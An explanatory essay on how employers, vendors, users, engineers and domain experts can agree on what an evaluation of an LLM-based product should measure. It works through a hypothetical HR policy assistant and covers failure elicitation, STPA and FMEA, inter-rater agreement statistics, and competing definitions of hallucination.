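# Agreeing on What an AI Evaluation Should Measure When Employers, Vendors, Users and Engineers Fear Different Failures

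## What is being evaluated, and who disagrees

An evaluation of an AI product is an organised attempt to measure how well the product does its job. If the product runs on a large language model (LLM), which is software trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text, testers usually give it questions or tasks and judge its responses. Companies use the results to choose between products, decide whether a product is ready for release, and check whether a recent change made it better or worse.

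People disagree when judging these products, partly because most have several groups with a stake in them, and those groups fear different failures. The groups are the management that answers for the product (the employer, for short), the vendor that sells it, the engineers who connect and maintain it, the people who use it, and often specialists in its subject matter. A manager may worry about invented facts while users complain that the tool never tells them anything, so a score that reassures one group may not reassure another. Some of the disagreement also comes from people testing different things without noticing.

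### The model and the product around it

Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) calls the model the "core engine" of a system. The system is the complete product around it. A model-level evaluation tests the model alone, typically with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks and a way of scoring the answers. A product-level evaluation tests everything the user meets: the model, the documents it can search, the instructions written for it, and the screen.

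The same weakness can cause different failures at the two levels. In Singapore AISI's example, a general-purpose model might make up a historical fact, while a customer-service chatbot might make up a refund policy. A high rank on a public leaderboard is little evidence that the chatbot will state the policy correctly, because the leaderboard's tasks don't test that company's refund policy.

The same model can score very differently depending on the product around it. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) ran 94 tasks from seven companies through four commercial agent products, which let a model carry out multi-step work. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 64.41 out of 100 inside Claude Code and 53.45 inside Codex. GPT-5.2 scored 39.47 inside Claude Code and 54.91 inside GitHub Copilot. Opus scored higher in all three products that ran both models, yet GPT-5.2 inside GitHub Copilot did about as well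 as Opus inside Codex. Three runs of the top combination gave a margin of error of about two points, much smaller than the gaps between products, though Lu and colleagues repeated only that combination. The tasks were long professional jobs such as investment reports, so nobody should expect an eleven-point gap in a simple question-answering tool. But buyers who have only a model's scores still don't know how a product that uses it would score.

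### A staff assistant, step by step

A hypothetical company of two thousand people buys an assistant from a vendor. Staff ask it about leave, expenses or working from home, and it answers from the company's policy documents. Tools for a company's own staff are common. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who work on deployed agents. Of those who answered a question about their main users, 52% named internal employees. Teams interviewed for the paper said they started with internal users because mistakes do less harm there and an expert is usually nearby.

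Suppose an employee asks whether unused leave carries over into next year. The product uses the standard components in IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a set of voluntary guidelines from Singapore. An input filter may first screen the question for problematic or sensitive content. A retrieval component then searches the policy documents, which the vendor's software has already cut into short passages, and picks out the few that look most relevant. The product sends the model those passages, the question and a system prompt, which contains standing instructions such as "answer only from the passages provided". The model writes an answer. An output filter may check it, and the interface shows it to the employee, perhaps with a link to the source. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

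Each step can fail on its own. The search can miss the passage on leave, or the model can overlook an exception for part-time staff. The system prompt can be so cautious that everyone gets "please contact HR". An employee sees only the final answer, while an engineer may spend the day looking at search scores, so they can form opposite views of the same product.

IMDA therefore separates output testing, which treats the whole application as a black box, from component testing, which examines its parts. Component testing can find faults that a correct answer hides. For example, the assistant might correctly say that five days of leave carry over, even though its search returned nothing about leave and the model guessed from what many employers allow. The employee who asked has no complaint, but the engineer has good reason to worry that the next answer will be wrong.

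### Construct, measurement, metric, criterion

People who argue about evaluation often use the word for several different decisions. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026), an interview study of teams that build LLM products, offers a useful set of distinctions.

A *construct* is a quality somebody cares about, such as accuracy or usefulness, before anyone has decided how to observe it. A *measurement* is any procedure that turns the construct into observations. It need not produce a number. For example, an HR officer who reads the retrieved passages and explains which ones are irrelevant is taking a measurement. A *metric* is a measurement that yields a number. A *criterion* defines what counts as good.

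Take the accuracy of the staff assistant's search. The construct is accuracy, here meaning that the search finds the right passages and leaves out the wrong ones. A common metric for this is the F1 score, which combines two fractions. Precision is the share of returned passages that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant passages that the search returned:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

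Suppose HR has marked 100 passages as relevant over a whole test. The search returns 120 passages, and 90 of them are on HR's list. Precision is 90/120, or 0.75, and recall is 90/100, or 0.90, which gives an F1 of about 0.82. If the criterion is an F1 above 0.95, the example van der Maden and colleagues use, this search fails. Even if the engineers removed every irrelevant passage, raising precision to 1, F1 would reach only about 0.947 because the search would still miss ten relevant passages.

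Somebody chose the 0.95, since the formula doesn't determine it, and somebody else could reasonably have chosen 0.8. Someone could also accept the number but object to the construct, arguing that employees don't care about passages at all. A better metric wouldn't resolve either objection.

In IMDA's guidelines, accuracy is a metric, the percentage of answers that match a reference answer. But two people can both say "we should measure accuracy" when one means that percentage and the other means something closer to "it shouldn't mislead our staff".

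Free-text answers raise a further problem because someone has to read them. In the method known as LLM-as-a-judge, another language model reads the question, the answer and written criteria ("does the answer state the carry-over limit?") and returns a score or a verdict. These judges are cheap enough to run on thousands of answers, but according to IMDA, they can give different verdicts on different runs and tend to favour longer answers.

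The evidence on the reliability of model judges is fairly encouraging. Lu and colleagues compared a model judge with two human experts on 1,000 rubric points (individual items on a marking scheme). The judge agreed with the stricter expert 85.0% of the time and with the more lenient one 89.7% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 84.7% of the time. The judge, Claude Opus 4.6, was also the top-scoring model in the benchmark, which is a reason for some caution when comparing different models, but less so when comparing the same model in different products.

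Many teams use model judges alongside human reviewers. Among the 31 respondents who told Pan and colleagues how they evaluate, 74% relied on human review and 52% used a model as judge. Every interviewed team with a model judge paired it with human checks. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) provides some support for the pairing. When assessing whether one business agent had completed its tasks, the model judge alone was right 75.6% of the time, human reviewers alone 67.9%, and the two together 82.1%. There were no significance tests, so the ranking could be due to chance.

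An ordinary automated judge works from a fixed set of material, whereas the newer designs in *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) gather evidence and run checks before they reach a verdict. When evaluating the staff assistant, a newer judge could open the current leave policy instead of relying on the passages it was given. Both kinds of judge apply criteria that people wrote, so automating the marking doesn't resolve a disagreement between management and staff about what a good answer is.

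### Two earlier studies

People were confusing qualities with metrics before the current products existed. For *Deconstructing NLG Evaluation*, Zhou, Daumé and colleagues (2022) interviewed 18 people who worked on text-generating systems and surveyed 61. When asked for a system's most important qualities, some interviewees named a metric. One said the team wanted a good text generator and had made sure its perplexity was competitive. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, which doesn't define what a good generator would do for anyone.

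In the survey, 54% of respondents thought it good practice to use as many automatic metrics as possible. Outside academia, 60% put usability among the most important qualities, compared with 38% of academics. These percentages are rough because the sample was small and mostly researchers, and the team recruited partly by asking contacts to pass the invitation on.

*Beyond the Comfort Zone* (Nahar, Kästner and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 26 people at Microsoft and 332 survey responses, 182 of them to the part about LLMs. One interviewee said the hardest thing had been answering "What is a bug?", and that the team had "gotten into so many arguments" over it. People looking at the same results also disagreed about the criterion for judging them. Another interviewee described engineers who treated a benchmark like an ordinary software test, where everything has to pass, when 63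 failures might just show the limits of the system.

Of the survey respondents, 76.6% reported manual effort in testing, and 50.6% had tried LLM judges. Van der Maden and colleagues cite the first figure as 76.6% of teams' effort, which is a much stronger claim. The survey data come from one large company, and fewer than 3% of the people who received the survey answered it.

### Nineteen practitioners and four levels

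The most direct evidence on disagreement between groups is the interview study by van der Maden and colleagues. Between February and May 2025, they interviewed 19 practitioners for 45 to 60 minutes each. Six were researchers, four designers, four software engineers, three data scientists and two marketing professionals. They worked in healthcare, legal services, education technology, enterprise software and consumer applications, at organisations ranging from startups to Fortune 500 companies. Nearly all built on existing models rather than training their own. Six worked on retrieval and question answering, the same tasks the staff assistant performs.

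The researchers used reflexive thematic analysis, a method in which they label passages of the transcripts, compare and revise the labels, and gradually group them into themes. Two of them coded three interviews independently, agreed on a shared list of labels, and then divided up the rest. Five challenges came out of this:

| Challenge | What practitioners described | Participants, of 19 |
|---|---|---|
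| Aligning on objectives | Teams cannot agree on what the evaluation should achieve | 10 |
| Establishing constructs | Nobody is sure what to measure or what "good" looks like | 13 |
| Choosing an approach | No systematic way to pick among methods | 13 |
| Technical and operational barriers | Unstable outputs, weak infrastructure, too few reviewers | 10 |
| Turning results into action | A score arrives and nobody knows what to change | 17 |

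Thirteen of the 19 also described alignment work, meaning workshops and other formal or informal sessions in which colleagues tried to agree on what to evaluate. One team settled on groundedness, roughly whether the documents support the answer, because it was the option people rejected least.

The counts record how many people described something in a loosely structured conversation, and a participant who never mentioned trouble with alignment may have had plenty of it. Ten of 19 participants described such trouble, which is decent evidence that the problem exists in quite different workplaces but too weak to show that about half of all teams have it.

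The study has other limits, most of which van der Maden and colleagues acknowledge. They relied on what people said they did, without observing them. They recruited through professional networks, social media and conferences, which probably favours people who already think about evaluation. They did not systematically compare organisations or measure outcomes, so the study cannot show whether the teams that held alignment sessions ended up with better evaluations or products. The interviews are also more than a year and a half old. A later survey by Lu and colleagues at least suggests that evaluation practice is still unsettled, since about a quarter of the 27 companies with AI products had no explicit evaluation criteria. But companies can lack criteria without anyone having argued over them.

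One participant, P16, a researcher at a large organisation who worked on legal document analysis, gave the clearest description of who disagrees. "My employer cares most about not having hallucinations" (loosely, content the model makes up), P16 said. The vendor "might care about something different" and the user "probably" did too, while the technical people were making sure the settings and the ranking system were good. P16 called these "four levels" of evaluation, each important to different people. P16 also said that an improvement from 80% to 95% could be "a cool technical achievement" even when it was unclear how it related to the user's experience.

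The account is useful because it is easy to picture the staff assistant's four groups in those positions. But P16 gives an actual concern for only two of them, the employer and the technical staff, and was openly guessing about what the vendor and the users wanted. Van der Maden and colleagues do not say who the vendor is. It could be the company that supplies the model or one that sells software built on it, and those two businesses would have different things to lose.

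## Listing the failures each group wants to avoid

P16 was guessing about the vendor and the users, and plenty of other teams are probably guessing too. Instead of guessing, someone should ask each group, before anyone proposes a metric, what the product could do that would make them regret having it.

### Asking each group separately

1. Talk to a few people from each group without the other groups in the room.
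2. Start with an open question, such as "What could this assistant do that would make you wish we'd never bought it?" Go through a prepared list of failures only afterwards.
3. Turn each answer into an event that somebody could recognise. "Hallucinations" is too vague. "It told someone that ten days of leave carry over, and the limit is five" will do.
4. For each event, write down who bears the cost, who can observe the failure and who can fix it.

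The reason for separate conversations is that few employees will complain about a tool in front of the manager who chose it. This argument rests on common sense rather than experiment.

Some evidence supports asking the open question first. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2025), in *Don't Forget the Teachers*, interviewed 23 educators and six people from different providers of LLM-based educational software. They asked an open question about concerns, then prompted people about standard harms such as toxic content, privacy violations and hallucinations. Several educators brought up extra workload and loss of autonomy, which were not among the prompts, so an interviewer who asked only about the standard harms might have missed both.

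But the prompts were useful too. The eighteenth educator was the first to bring up toxic or biased content unprompted, although earlier interviewees had opinions about it once asked. The researchers took five interviews in a row without a new harm as a sign that they had heard enough. If the interviews were numbered in order, a team that stopped at that point would have finished after the eleventh educator. A company that talks to three people per group should therefore bring a list of harms to ask about.

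A flawed prototype can also help people identify the failures they want to avoid. P8, a data scientist interviewed by van der Maden and colleagues, deliberately used an imperfect one so that the team would "see these errors" and think about what to build in response. For the staff assistant, a page of ten real answers, several of them bad, would give HR something to object to. Persona workshops, in which colleagues answer as imagined users, are a fallback when real users aren't available.

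### Why the lists differ

The three questions in step 4 also suggest that the groups disagree because each one most fears the failures that it suffers from, can see and can't fix. This explanation is worth testing on each of the staff assistant's groups.

The employer bears the consequences when a false answer leads to a grievance or to leave it never meant to grant. Managers see few individual answers, so they usually learn of a failure through a complaint, and they can't repair the software themselves. This is consistent with P16's employer caring most about hallucinations.

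Users lose time, and sometimes money or days of leave. They notice immediately when the assistant refuses to answer and sends them to HR. They are much less likely to spot a false rule, because they ask about carrying over leave when they don't know the limit. If management judges the assistant by staff complaints, which will mostly be about refusals, it will underestimate how often the assistant gives wrong answers.

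Engineers can see the search results, can repair some of the components, and get called when something breaks, so they have reason to care about faults that haven't hurt anyone yet.

One bad answer can damage a vendor's sales to other customers. A provider in the study by Harvey and colleagues, describing an inappropriate reply to a pupil, said, "I only need one student or one teacher to tweet." A vendor can change its own instructions and filters, but it often rents the model from somebody else. Another provider said it had to retest its prompts and guardrails whenever the underlying model changed.

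The domain experts here are HR specialists. They can recognise a wrong answer that everybody else would accept, they deal with the consequences, and they can rewrite a confusing policy document. They are likely to worry most about missing exceptions and outdated rules.

The educators, who are both users and domain experts, give the explanation some support, since they seem to have feared a failure less when they could fix it. Ten of the 23 had noticed a hallucination themselves, but only six of those ten were among the more worried. Many felt they could check material before it reached students, or teach students to check it. They worried more when they imagined students using the software without them.

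The harms people named also depended on what they could observe. Providers concentrated on harms that show up in the software's outputs. Educators volunteered all nine harms in the study's summary, while providers volunteered five, counting any harm that at least one provider mentioned. The other four were damage to students' social development, more work for teachers, less autonomy for teachers, and wider inequality, none of which anyone could detect by reading chatbot replies.

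The comparison is a little unfair, because a harm counted if even one person mentioned it, and 23 educators were interviewed but only six providers. But the first provider interviewed named every harm that any of the six mentioned, so a few more providers might not have added much. The interviews took place from November 2023 to February 2024 and concern schools, so the particular harms won't carry over to an HR tool.

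Self-interest doesn't fully explain these fears. Teachers raised poor social development as a concern, though the harm would fall on students, not on them. People worry on behalf of others, so a manager who lists users' fears by considering only their self-interest will leave some out.

### The same output, judged differently

Even people looking at the same response can disagree about whether anything went wrong. P7, a researcher on a voice interface for cars, told van der Maden and colleagues that when people thought aloud while using the system, the model sometimes did something only "roughly related" to what they had done. The technical staff saw this as a bug, while the user's reaction was "oh, cool, that was so cool".

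The technical staff were presumably comparing the response with what the system was supposed to do, while the user was comparing it with what they wanted. Both comparisons are reasonable, and in a car the user may well be the better judge. With the staff assistant, however, an employee may be delighted with an answer that gives the wrong leave balance.

The reverse can also happen. P14's team was building a training-support chatbot that hadn't seemed patronising to them, but a young Black woman they gave it to found it "really patronizing". These two anecdotes come from one set of interviews, so they show that such disagreements happen but not how often.

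Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, surveyed 388 users of general chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude in late 2025. Of the 170 responses about frustrations, 38 (22.4%) concerned hallucination, the most common complaint, and 26 (15.3%) concerned censorship, meaning refusals and blocked creative requests. Users therefore share employers' fear of invented answers, in addition to fearing unhelpful ones.

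Complaints about unhelpfulness still outnumber complaints about false statements. Lost context, usage limits, slow responses, ignored instructions, wordiness and repetition together drew another 82 mentions. An evaluation that tested only for false statements would miss most of what annoyed these people.

Awan and colleagues describe a direct trade-off between two failures, hallucination and censorship. This is plausible for a policy assistant, where a model that answers only when its confidence is high will also decline questions it could have answered. It is less convincing for the complaints in the survey, because a filter that blocks a violent short story doesn't stop a model from inventing a citation.

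The respondents came mostly from technology forums on Reddit and professional networks, so ordinary office staff may have different complaints. Nobody independently checked how the team sorted the responses into themes, and the percentages are rough.

A larger comparison puts users and builders side by side. Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, asked 202 US workers and 197 US developers what an AI system should be like when it helps with particular work tasks. There were 171 tasks and twelve pairs of opposed traits, which people rated on a five-point scale. The largest differences were these:

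| Workers leaned towards | Developers leaned towards | Average gap in points | Sectors with a clear gap, of 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straightforward | Polite | 1.62 | 16 |
| Tolerant | Strict | 0.89 | 5 |
| Practical | Imaginative | 0.85 | 2 |
| Flexible | Determined | 0.74 | 9 |

On whether a system should adapt to the individual, and on how much insight it should show, no sector had a clear gap.

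The question behind the large politeness gap asked whether the system should be polite "even if that means not being fully honest", so workers who disagreed were rejecting dishonesty and may have had no objection to politeness. The averages also overstate the typical disagreement, because they cover only the sectors where the gap was statistically significant and at least half a point.

The figures in the table come from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, imitating workers and developers across 10,131 tasks. Ranjit and colleagues checked its ratings against the human ones. The politeness gap was almost the same in the human ratings alone, but some smaller differences, such as precise versus simple, did not match. The politeness result is therefore reasonably solid for the specific question asked, and the other results deserve less weight. The "developers" were also mostly people in software, data and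 IT jobs who used AI every week, and many may never have built an AI product.

People's stated preferences may also be a poor guide to what goes wrong. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2026) compares the same survey with 214 workplace incidents, drawn mostly from news reports. Excessive politeness, the subject of the biggest disagreement in the survey, figured in 0.4% of the mismatched tasks. The most common mismatch, at 58.8%, was a "basic" system where workers wanted a "precise" one. In legal work, the usual problem was an imaginative system making up references.

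They attribute 83.6% of the incidents to a mismatch between the system's traits and workers' preferences. That figure is hard to take at face value because a language model judged whether each mismatch had caused the incident, and almost any error can count as a lack of precision. They also say that developers may be responsible for 74% of the mismatched tasks, but the developers in the survey hadn't built the systems in the news. The contrast with the preference survey is more useful than either percentage because it gives teams a reason to look at past incidents as well as ask people what they want. News reports have their own bias, since they rarely cover minor failures such as a tool that wastes four minutes a day.

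What users want from an AI assistant also changes from task to task. According to *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?* (2026), workers handing over tasks they found pointless wanted AI that was fast, simple and decisive, and cared less about explanations or extreme precision. The same person may want a one-line answer when looking up an expense code, but the full rule with its source when asking about parental leave. Step 1 therefore works better with questions about particular tasks than with questions about "the assistant".

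### From unwanted outcomes to tests

By this stage a team has many complaints from several groups, at different levels of detail. It can organise them using system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a safety engineering method used mainly on systems such as aircraft. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) argues for using STPA on everyday software that contains machine learning.

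STPA starts with a *loss*, an event that some stakeholder wants to avoid, and works backwards. A *hazard* is a condition that could lead to the loss. A *constraint* is a condition that must hold to prevent the hazard. A *controller* is whatever enforces the constraint, such as an automatic check, a person or a training course.

For the staff assistant, the chain might go like this:

- **Loss:** an employee forfeits five days of leave after relying on a wrong answer.
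- **Hazard:** the assistant states a carry-over limit that differs from the current policy.
- **Constraint:** any limit it states must match the current policy, and if it can't find one it must say so.
- **Test:** put forty leave questions to it, ten of which the documents don't answer, and have HR check the replies.

P8 told van der Maden and colleagues about a version of the method that starts by listing "the things you don't want to happen", derives hazards and constraints from them, and treats the constraints as product requirements. A matrix linked every test to a set of requirements, so a failed test showed which requirement had not been met. This is an advantage over a single quality score because people can trace each test back to an outcome that a group said it feared. But a failed test won't necessarily show which component to repair. A wrong carry-over limit could come from the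 search, the model or an old document.

In the later stages of STPA, the analyst examines how the controllers themselves might fail. Suppose the vendor adds an output filter that blocks any answer it can't match to a passage. The analyst asks what happens if the filter acts when it shouldn't, acts too late or doesn't act at all. Hong and colleagues give, as one example, output validation that suppresses correct answers. Users of the staff assistant fear exactly this failure, and it's better to find out during the analysis that the employer's safeguard could cause it.

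The main risk is that the list grows too long. Hong and colleagues tried the method on a simple chatbot that recommends hiking trails, with GPT-4o doing much of the listing. They identified 20 stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. They then merged the hazards into 50 and designed controllers for three. Running the model over all the losses cost less than two dollars, but reading the results was harder, and they warn that the analysis can quickly become unmanageable.

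Many of the losses in the paper only restate a value as its absence, such as "lack of personalization", which adds nothing to what the team already knew. Losses collected from people and described as events should be fewer and more useful, though this is a judgement from one worked example. The paper doesn't test whether teams that use the method build better products.

### How a risk score can hide a severe failure

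Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts instead with the functions of a system or the steps of a process. The analyst lists these, works out how each could go wrong, and then records the causes and effects (*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, 2025). Engineers will find this natural because they already think of the assistant as a search step, a model step and a filter.

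Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) can cover more than the software. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adapts FMEA to AI and pairs each failure with its causes, observable signals and controls. The causes include changes to the documents a system searches, and organisational weaknesses such as unclear escalation paths. But because FMEA starts from the parts, it can easily miss a failure in which every part does its job. For example, a cautious system prompt and a strict filter may both work as intended and leave an employee with no answer.

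The familiar form of FMEA also gives each failure a score. In the generic procedure that *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025) sets out, analysts rate severity (S), likelihood of occurrence (O) and difficulty of detection (D). They multiply the ratings to get a risk priority number:

$$\text{RPN} = S \times O \times D$$

Here are three failures of the staff assistant with invented ratings from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst:

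| Failure | S | O | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends people to HR when the documents hold the answer | 4 | 9 | 2 | 72 |
| Buries a one-line answer in five paragraphs | 3 | 9 | 2 | 54 |
| Shows an employee a confidential redundancy plan | 10 | 1 | 5 | 50 |

A team working down this list would shorten the answers before securing the redundancy plan. The leak has the highest possible severity rating, but its low likelihood brings its score down. If the engineers then added an alert that reports a leak within a minute, D would fall from 5 to 2 and the leak's score would drop to 20. Somebody would still have read the document before the alert sounded.

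Part of the trouble is that the ratings are only rankings. Multiplying them treats a severity of 10 as two and a half times as bad as a 4, though the ratings only mean that a 10 is worse.

Combining several groups' ratings hides where they disagree. If the employer gives an invented rule a severity rating of 9 and users give it a 3, the average of 6 reflects neither group's opinion. A team trying to find these disagreements needs to see the separate ratings.

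The simplest correction is to look at severity alone before multiplying it by anything else. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) applies FMEA to failures of AI agents and multiplies severity, probability and exposure, but it also sends failures in the top two severity categories to a human reviewer. The staff assistant's team could do the same with any failure that at least one group rates 9 or 10 for severity, however unlikely it seems.

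STPA's starting point is probably better for reaching agreement, because users and managers can describe an outcome they fear without knowing what a retrieval component is. Engineers can then look for causes using FMEA's step-by-step search. FMEA's multiplied score is the part most worth leaving out.

### The staff assistant's list

A first list for the staff assistant might look like the one below. The last column shows which group would probably rank each failure higher than the others would. These entries are guesses based on the three questions, and the interview results should take precedence.

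| Failure | Who bears the cost | Who can observe it | Who can fix it | Ranked highest by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States a leave rule that no policy contains | Employee, employer | HR; the employee only later | Vendor, engineers | Employer |
| Shows an employee a confidential document | Employer, people named in it | Engineers, from access logs | Engineers | Employer |
| Says "please contact HR" when the documents hold the answer | Employee, HR | Employee, at once | Vendor | Users |
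| Buries a one-line answer in five paragraphs | Employee | Employee, at once | Vendor | Users |
| Gives the general rule and omits the exception for part-time staff | Part-time staff | HR | Vendor, engineers, HR | Domain experts |
| Quotes last year's policy | Employee, HR | HR | HR, engineers | Domain experts |
| Guesses correctly after the search finds nothing | Nobody yet | Engineers, from search logs | Engineers, vendor | Engineers |
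| Gives an offensive reply that someone posts online | Vendor, employer | Anyone | Vendor | Vendor |

A list compiled from complaints would never include the correct guess. The outdated policy may not need a new metric if HR can delete the old document right away, although someone should check that the search no longer returns it.

Invented rules and needless referrals to HR are harder to deal with separately. The vendor can reduce invented rules by making the system prompt more cautious, but this will probably send more people to HR with questions the assistant could have answered. The employer and the users would both be right to object to a test that counted only one of these failures.

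## Telling disputes about words from disputes about priorities

People listing the failures they fear may use the same word to mean different things. Suppose the manager and the engineer both put "hallucination" at the top of their lists. The manager means a false rule, and the engineer means any statement that the search results don't support. They will agree on a metric and then disagree about its results. Two other people might argue for weeks about the word while wanting the same product.

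The cheapest way to find out what kind of dispute a team has is to get everyone to judge the same answers.

### Labelling the same twenty answers

1. Pick about twenty real answers from the assistant, each with its question and the passages that the search returned. Include plenty that might divide people, since everyone will agree about the obvious ones.
2. Ask at least one person from each group to label them alone. For every answer, they record whether it contains a hallucination, how serious its worst fault is from 1 to 4, whether they would want an employee to receive it, and a one-sentence reason.
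3. Put the labels side by side and look for the cause of each mismatch.

The reasons matter more than the labels here. They usually point to one of four causes:

- One person made a mistake, such as overlooking a sentence in the passage.
- Both people describe the answer in the same way but define the word differently.
- Both see a fault, but one thinks it serious and the other thinks it trivial.
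- Both accept that the answer is correct and harmless, and one of them just doesn't like it.

It helps to rule out mistakes first, by showing the person the sentence they missed and seeing whether they change the label. This works badly when the person's boss is in the room. A person who is outnumbered may also still be right. In interviews by van der Maden and colleagues, for example, a young woman found a training chatbot patronising, which the team building it had not noticed.

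Two people can check whether they define a term differently by discussing a case without using it. Suppose the assistant correctly says that five days of leave carry over, although its search found nothing. Each person can say whether any passage supports the answer and whether the answer is true. If both say that the answer is true but no passage supports it, and they still disagree about whether it is a hallucination, they disagree only about what "hallucination" means.

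This way of sorting is a practical suggestion, not a tested method, and some mismatches will have two causes at once.

### Putting a number on agreement

Suppose the manager and the engineer have labelled the twenty answers. They agree that 6 are hallucinations and 8 are not. The engineer alone flags 5, and the manager alone flags 1. They agree on 14 out of 20, or 70%.

That sounds respectable, but two people who labelled at random would also agree on a good many answers. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

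$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of answers on which the two people agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. The manager flagged 7 of the 20 answers (0.35) and the engineer flagged 11 (0.55). By chance, both would flag an answer 0.35 × 0.55 of the time and both would clear it 0.65 × 0.45 of the time, so $p_e$ is 0.485. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.485) / (1 − 0.485), or about 0.42, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

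Twenty answers give only a rough estimate. An approximate 95% confidence interval for this kappa runs from 0.03 to 0.81, so a rise to 0.5 next month would not be good evidence that agreement had improved. A sample chosen to divide people will also show less agreement than everyday answers would.

Cohen's kappa compares two people. For several groups, Krippendorff's alpha is more convenient because it handles any number of people and tolerates missing labels. It can also treat a severity rating of 1 against 4 as a bigger disagreement than 1 against 2. It compares the observed disagreement, $D_o$, with the disagreement that chance would produce, $D_e$:

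$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

A low value of either statistic doesn't reveal why people disagree or who is right. In this invented case, the reasons show that the six mismatches have quite different causes:

- Three are correct guesses that no passage supported. Only the engineer flagged them.
- One is a false limit quoted from last year's policy. Only the manager flagged it.
- One is an answer of fifteen days, taken from a passage that says five. The manager misread the passage and cleared the answer.
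- One gives the wrong room number for the HR office. The engineer flagged it, and the manager thought it too trivial to count.

Four of the six disagreements come from different definitions, one is a mistake and one is about severity. Kappa would still be 0.42 if all six were mistakes.

Kappa can also be low when people rarely disagree. Suppose the manager flags one answer out of twenty for leaking confidential information, and the engineer flags a different one. They agree on 18 answers, or 90%. But chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement because both clear almost everything, so kappa is about −0.05. When a failure is rare and serious, reading the two flagged answers together makes more sense than worrying about the statistic.

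### What counts as a hallucination

The word "hallucination" causes trouble because it has at least three common meanings. It can mean a statement that the supplied source doesn't support, a false statement, or a wrong answer given when the system should have declined to answer. An answer can be a hallucination under one meaning but not another.

Suppose the current rule lets full-time staff carry over five days and part-time staff three. Contractors carry over none, but no document mentions them.

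| The assistant's answer | Unsupported by the retrieved passages | False | Wrong where it should have declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Five days", after the search finds nothing | Yes | No | No |
| "Ten days", quoted from last year's policy | No | Yes | No |
| "Fifteen days", from a passage that says five | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Contractors carry over five days" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Full-time staff carry over five days", to a part-timer | No | No | No |

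Researchers have not settled on a definition of hallucination either. *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2025) proposes a broad one, which covers any unhedged statement that a human expert judges incoherent, incorrect or unverified. "Unverified" includes failing to cite a source, so a correct answer about leave is a hallucination under this definition if it cites no source.

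Some descriptions merge several meanings. OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* describes a widely used hallucination score from the software company Vectara as covering "unsupported or false statements". The detector behind the score compares a text with the source it was based on. The answer giving the outdated ten-day limit matches its source, so a manager reading the description could reasonably, but wrongly, expect the score to catch the error.

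The last row of the table is not a hallucination under any of the three meanings, though it could still lead the part-timer to waste a holiday request. Reiter would count it as one, arguing in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward* (2025) that any statement that leads the reader to believe something untrue should count, even if it is literally true. Reiter's example is a basketball report that names the top scorer for the Grizzlies and then says that Isaiah Thomas added 15 points. Thomas did score 15, but for the other team.

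For the staff assistant, this definition is probably the closest to what employees care about. It is also the hardest to apply, because whoever labels the answer must know who asked and guess what that person would conclude.

A definition will still leave borderline cases. Reiter mentions readers who disagreed over a claim about a team's "frontcourt" because some thought the word covered three players and others thought it covered two. In HR, "managers normally approve this" could cause the same problem.

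### Rankings that reverse

The choice of definition can change which model looks better. Here are figures from autumn 2026 for two leading models, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra:

| Test | What the rate counts | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience | Wrong answers, as a share of all responses that weren't correct | 4.3% | 49.8% |
| Vectara's summarisation test | Summaries that the supplied article doesn't support | 12.1% | 8.7% |

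Lower is better in both rows, so Argon wins easily on AA-Omniscience, and Astra wins on Vectara's test.

The four figures come from a website that collects benchmark scores, and some are better confirmed than others. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) gives 4% for Argon. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 51% for Astra in September, on an earlier set of questions. The firm has since removed the questions that had become too easy, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The Vectara figures are second-hand and much closer together, so Astra's lead there is less certain than Argon's on AA-Omniscience.

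The two tests measure different things. AA-Omniscience tests what a model can recall, and a model that doesn't know an answer scores best by saying so. Vectara measures factual consistency, meaning whether a model sticks to the text it is given. A model could stick to a supplied article and still guess recklessly when answering from memory.

*Beware AI's Tall Tales*, a University of Hong Kong test of 37 Chinese and American models, supports treating these as separate abilities. It scored factual hallucinations separately from "faithful" ones, which depart from the supplied material or instructions, and most models were better at avoiding the second kind. Its top models were from the GPT-5 generation, so its rankings are out of date.

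The AA-Omniscience rate is also easy to misread. Artificial Analysis defines it as:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}$$

The formula leaves out correct answers. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a rate of 92%, which means that when it didn't answer correctly, it nearly always gave a wrong answer instead of declining. It does not mean that 92% of its answers were wrong.

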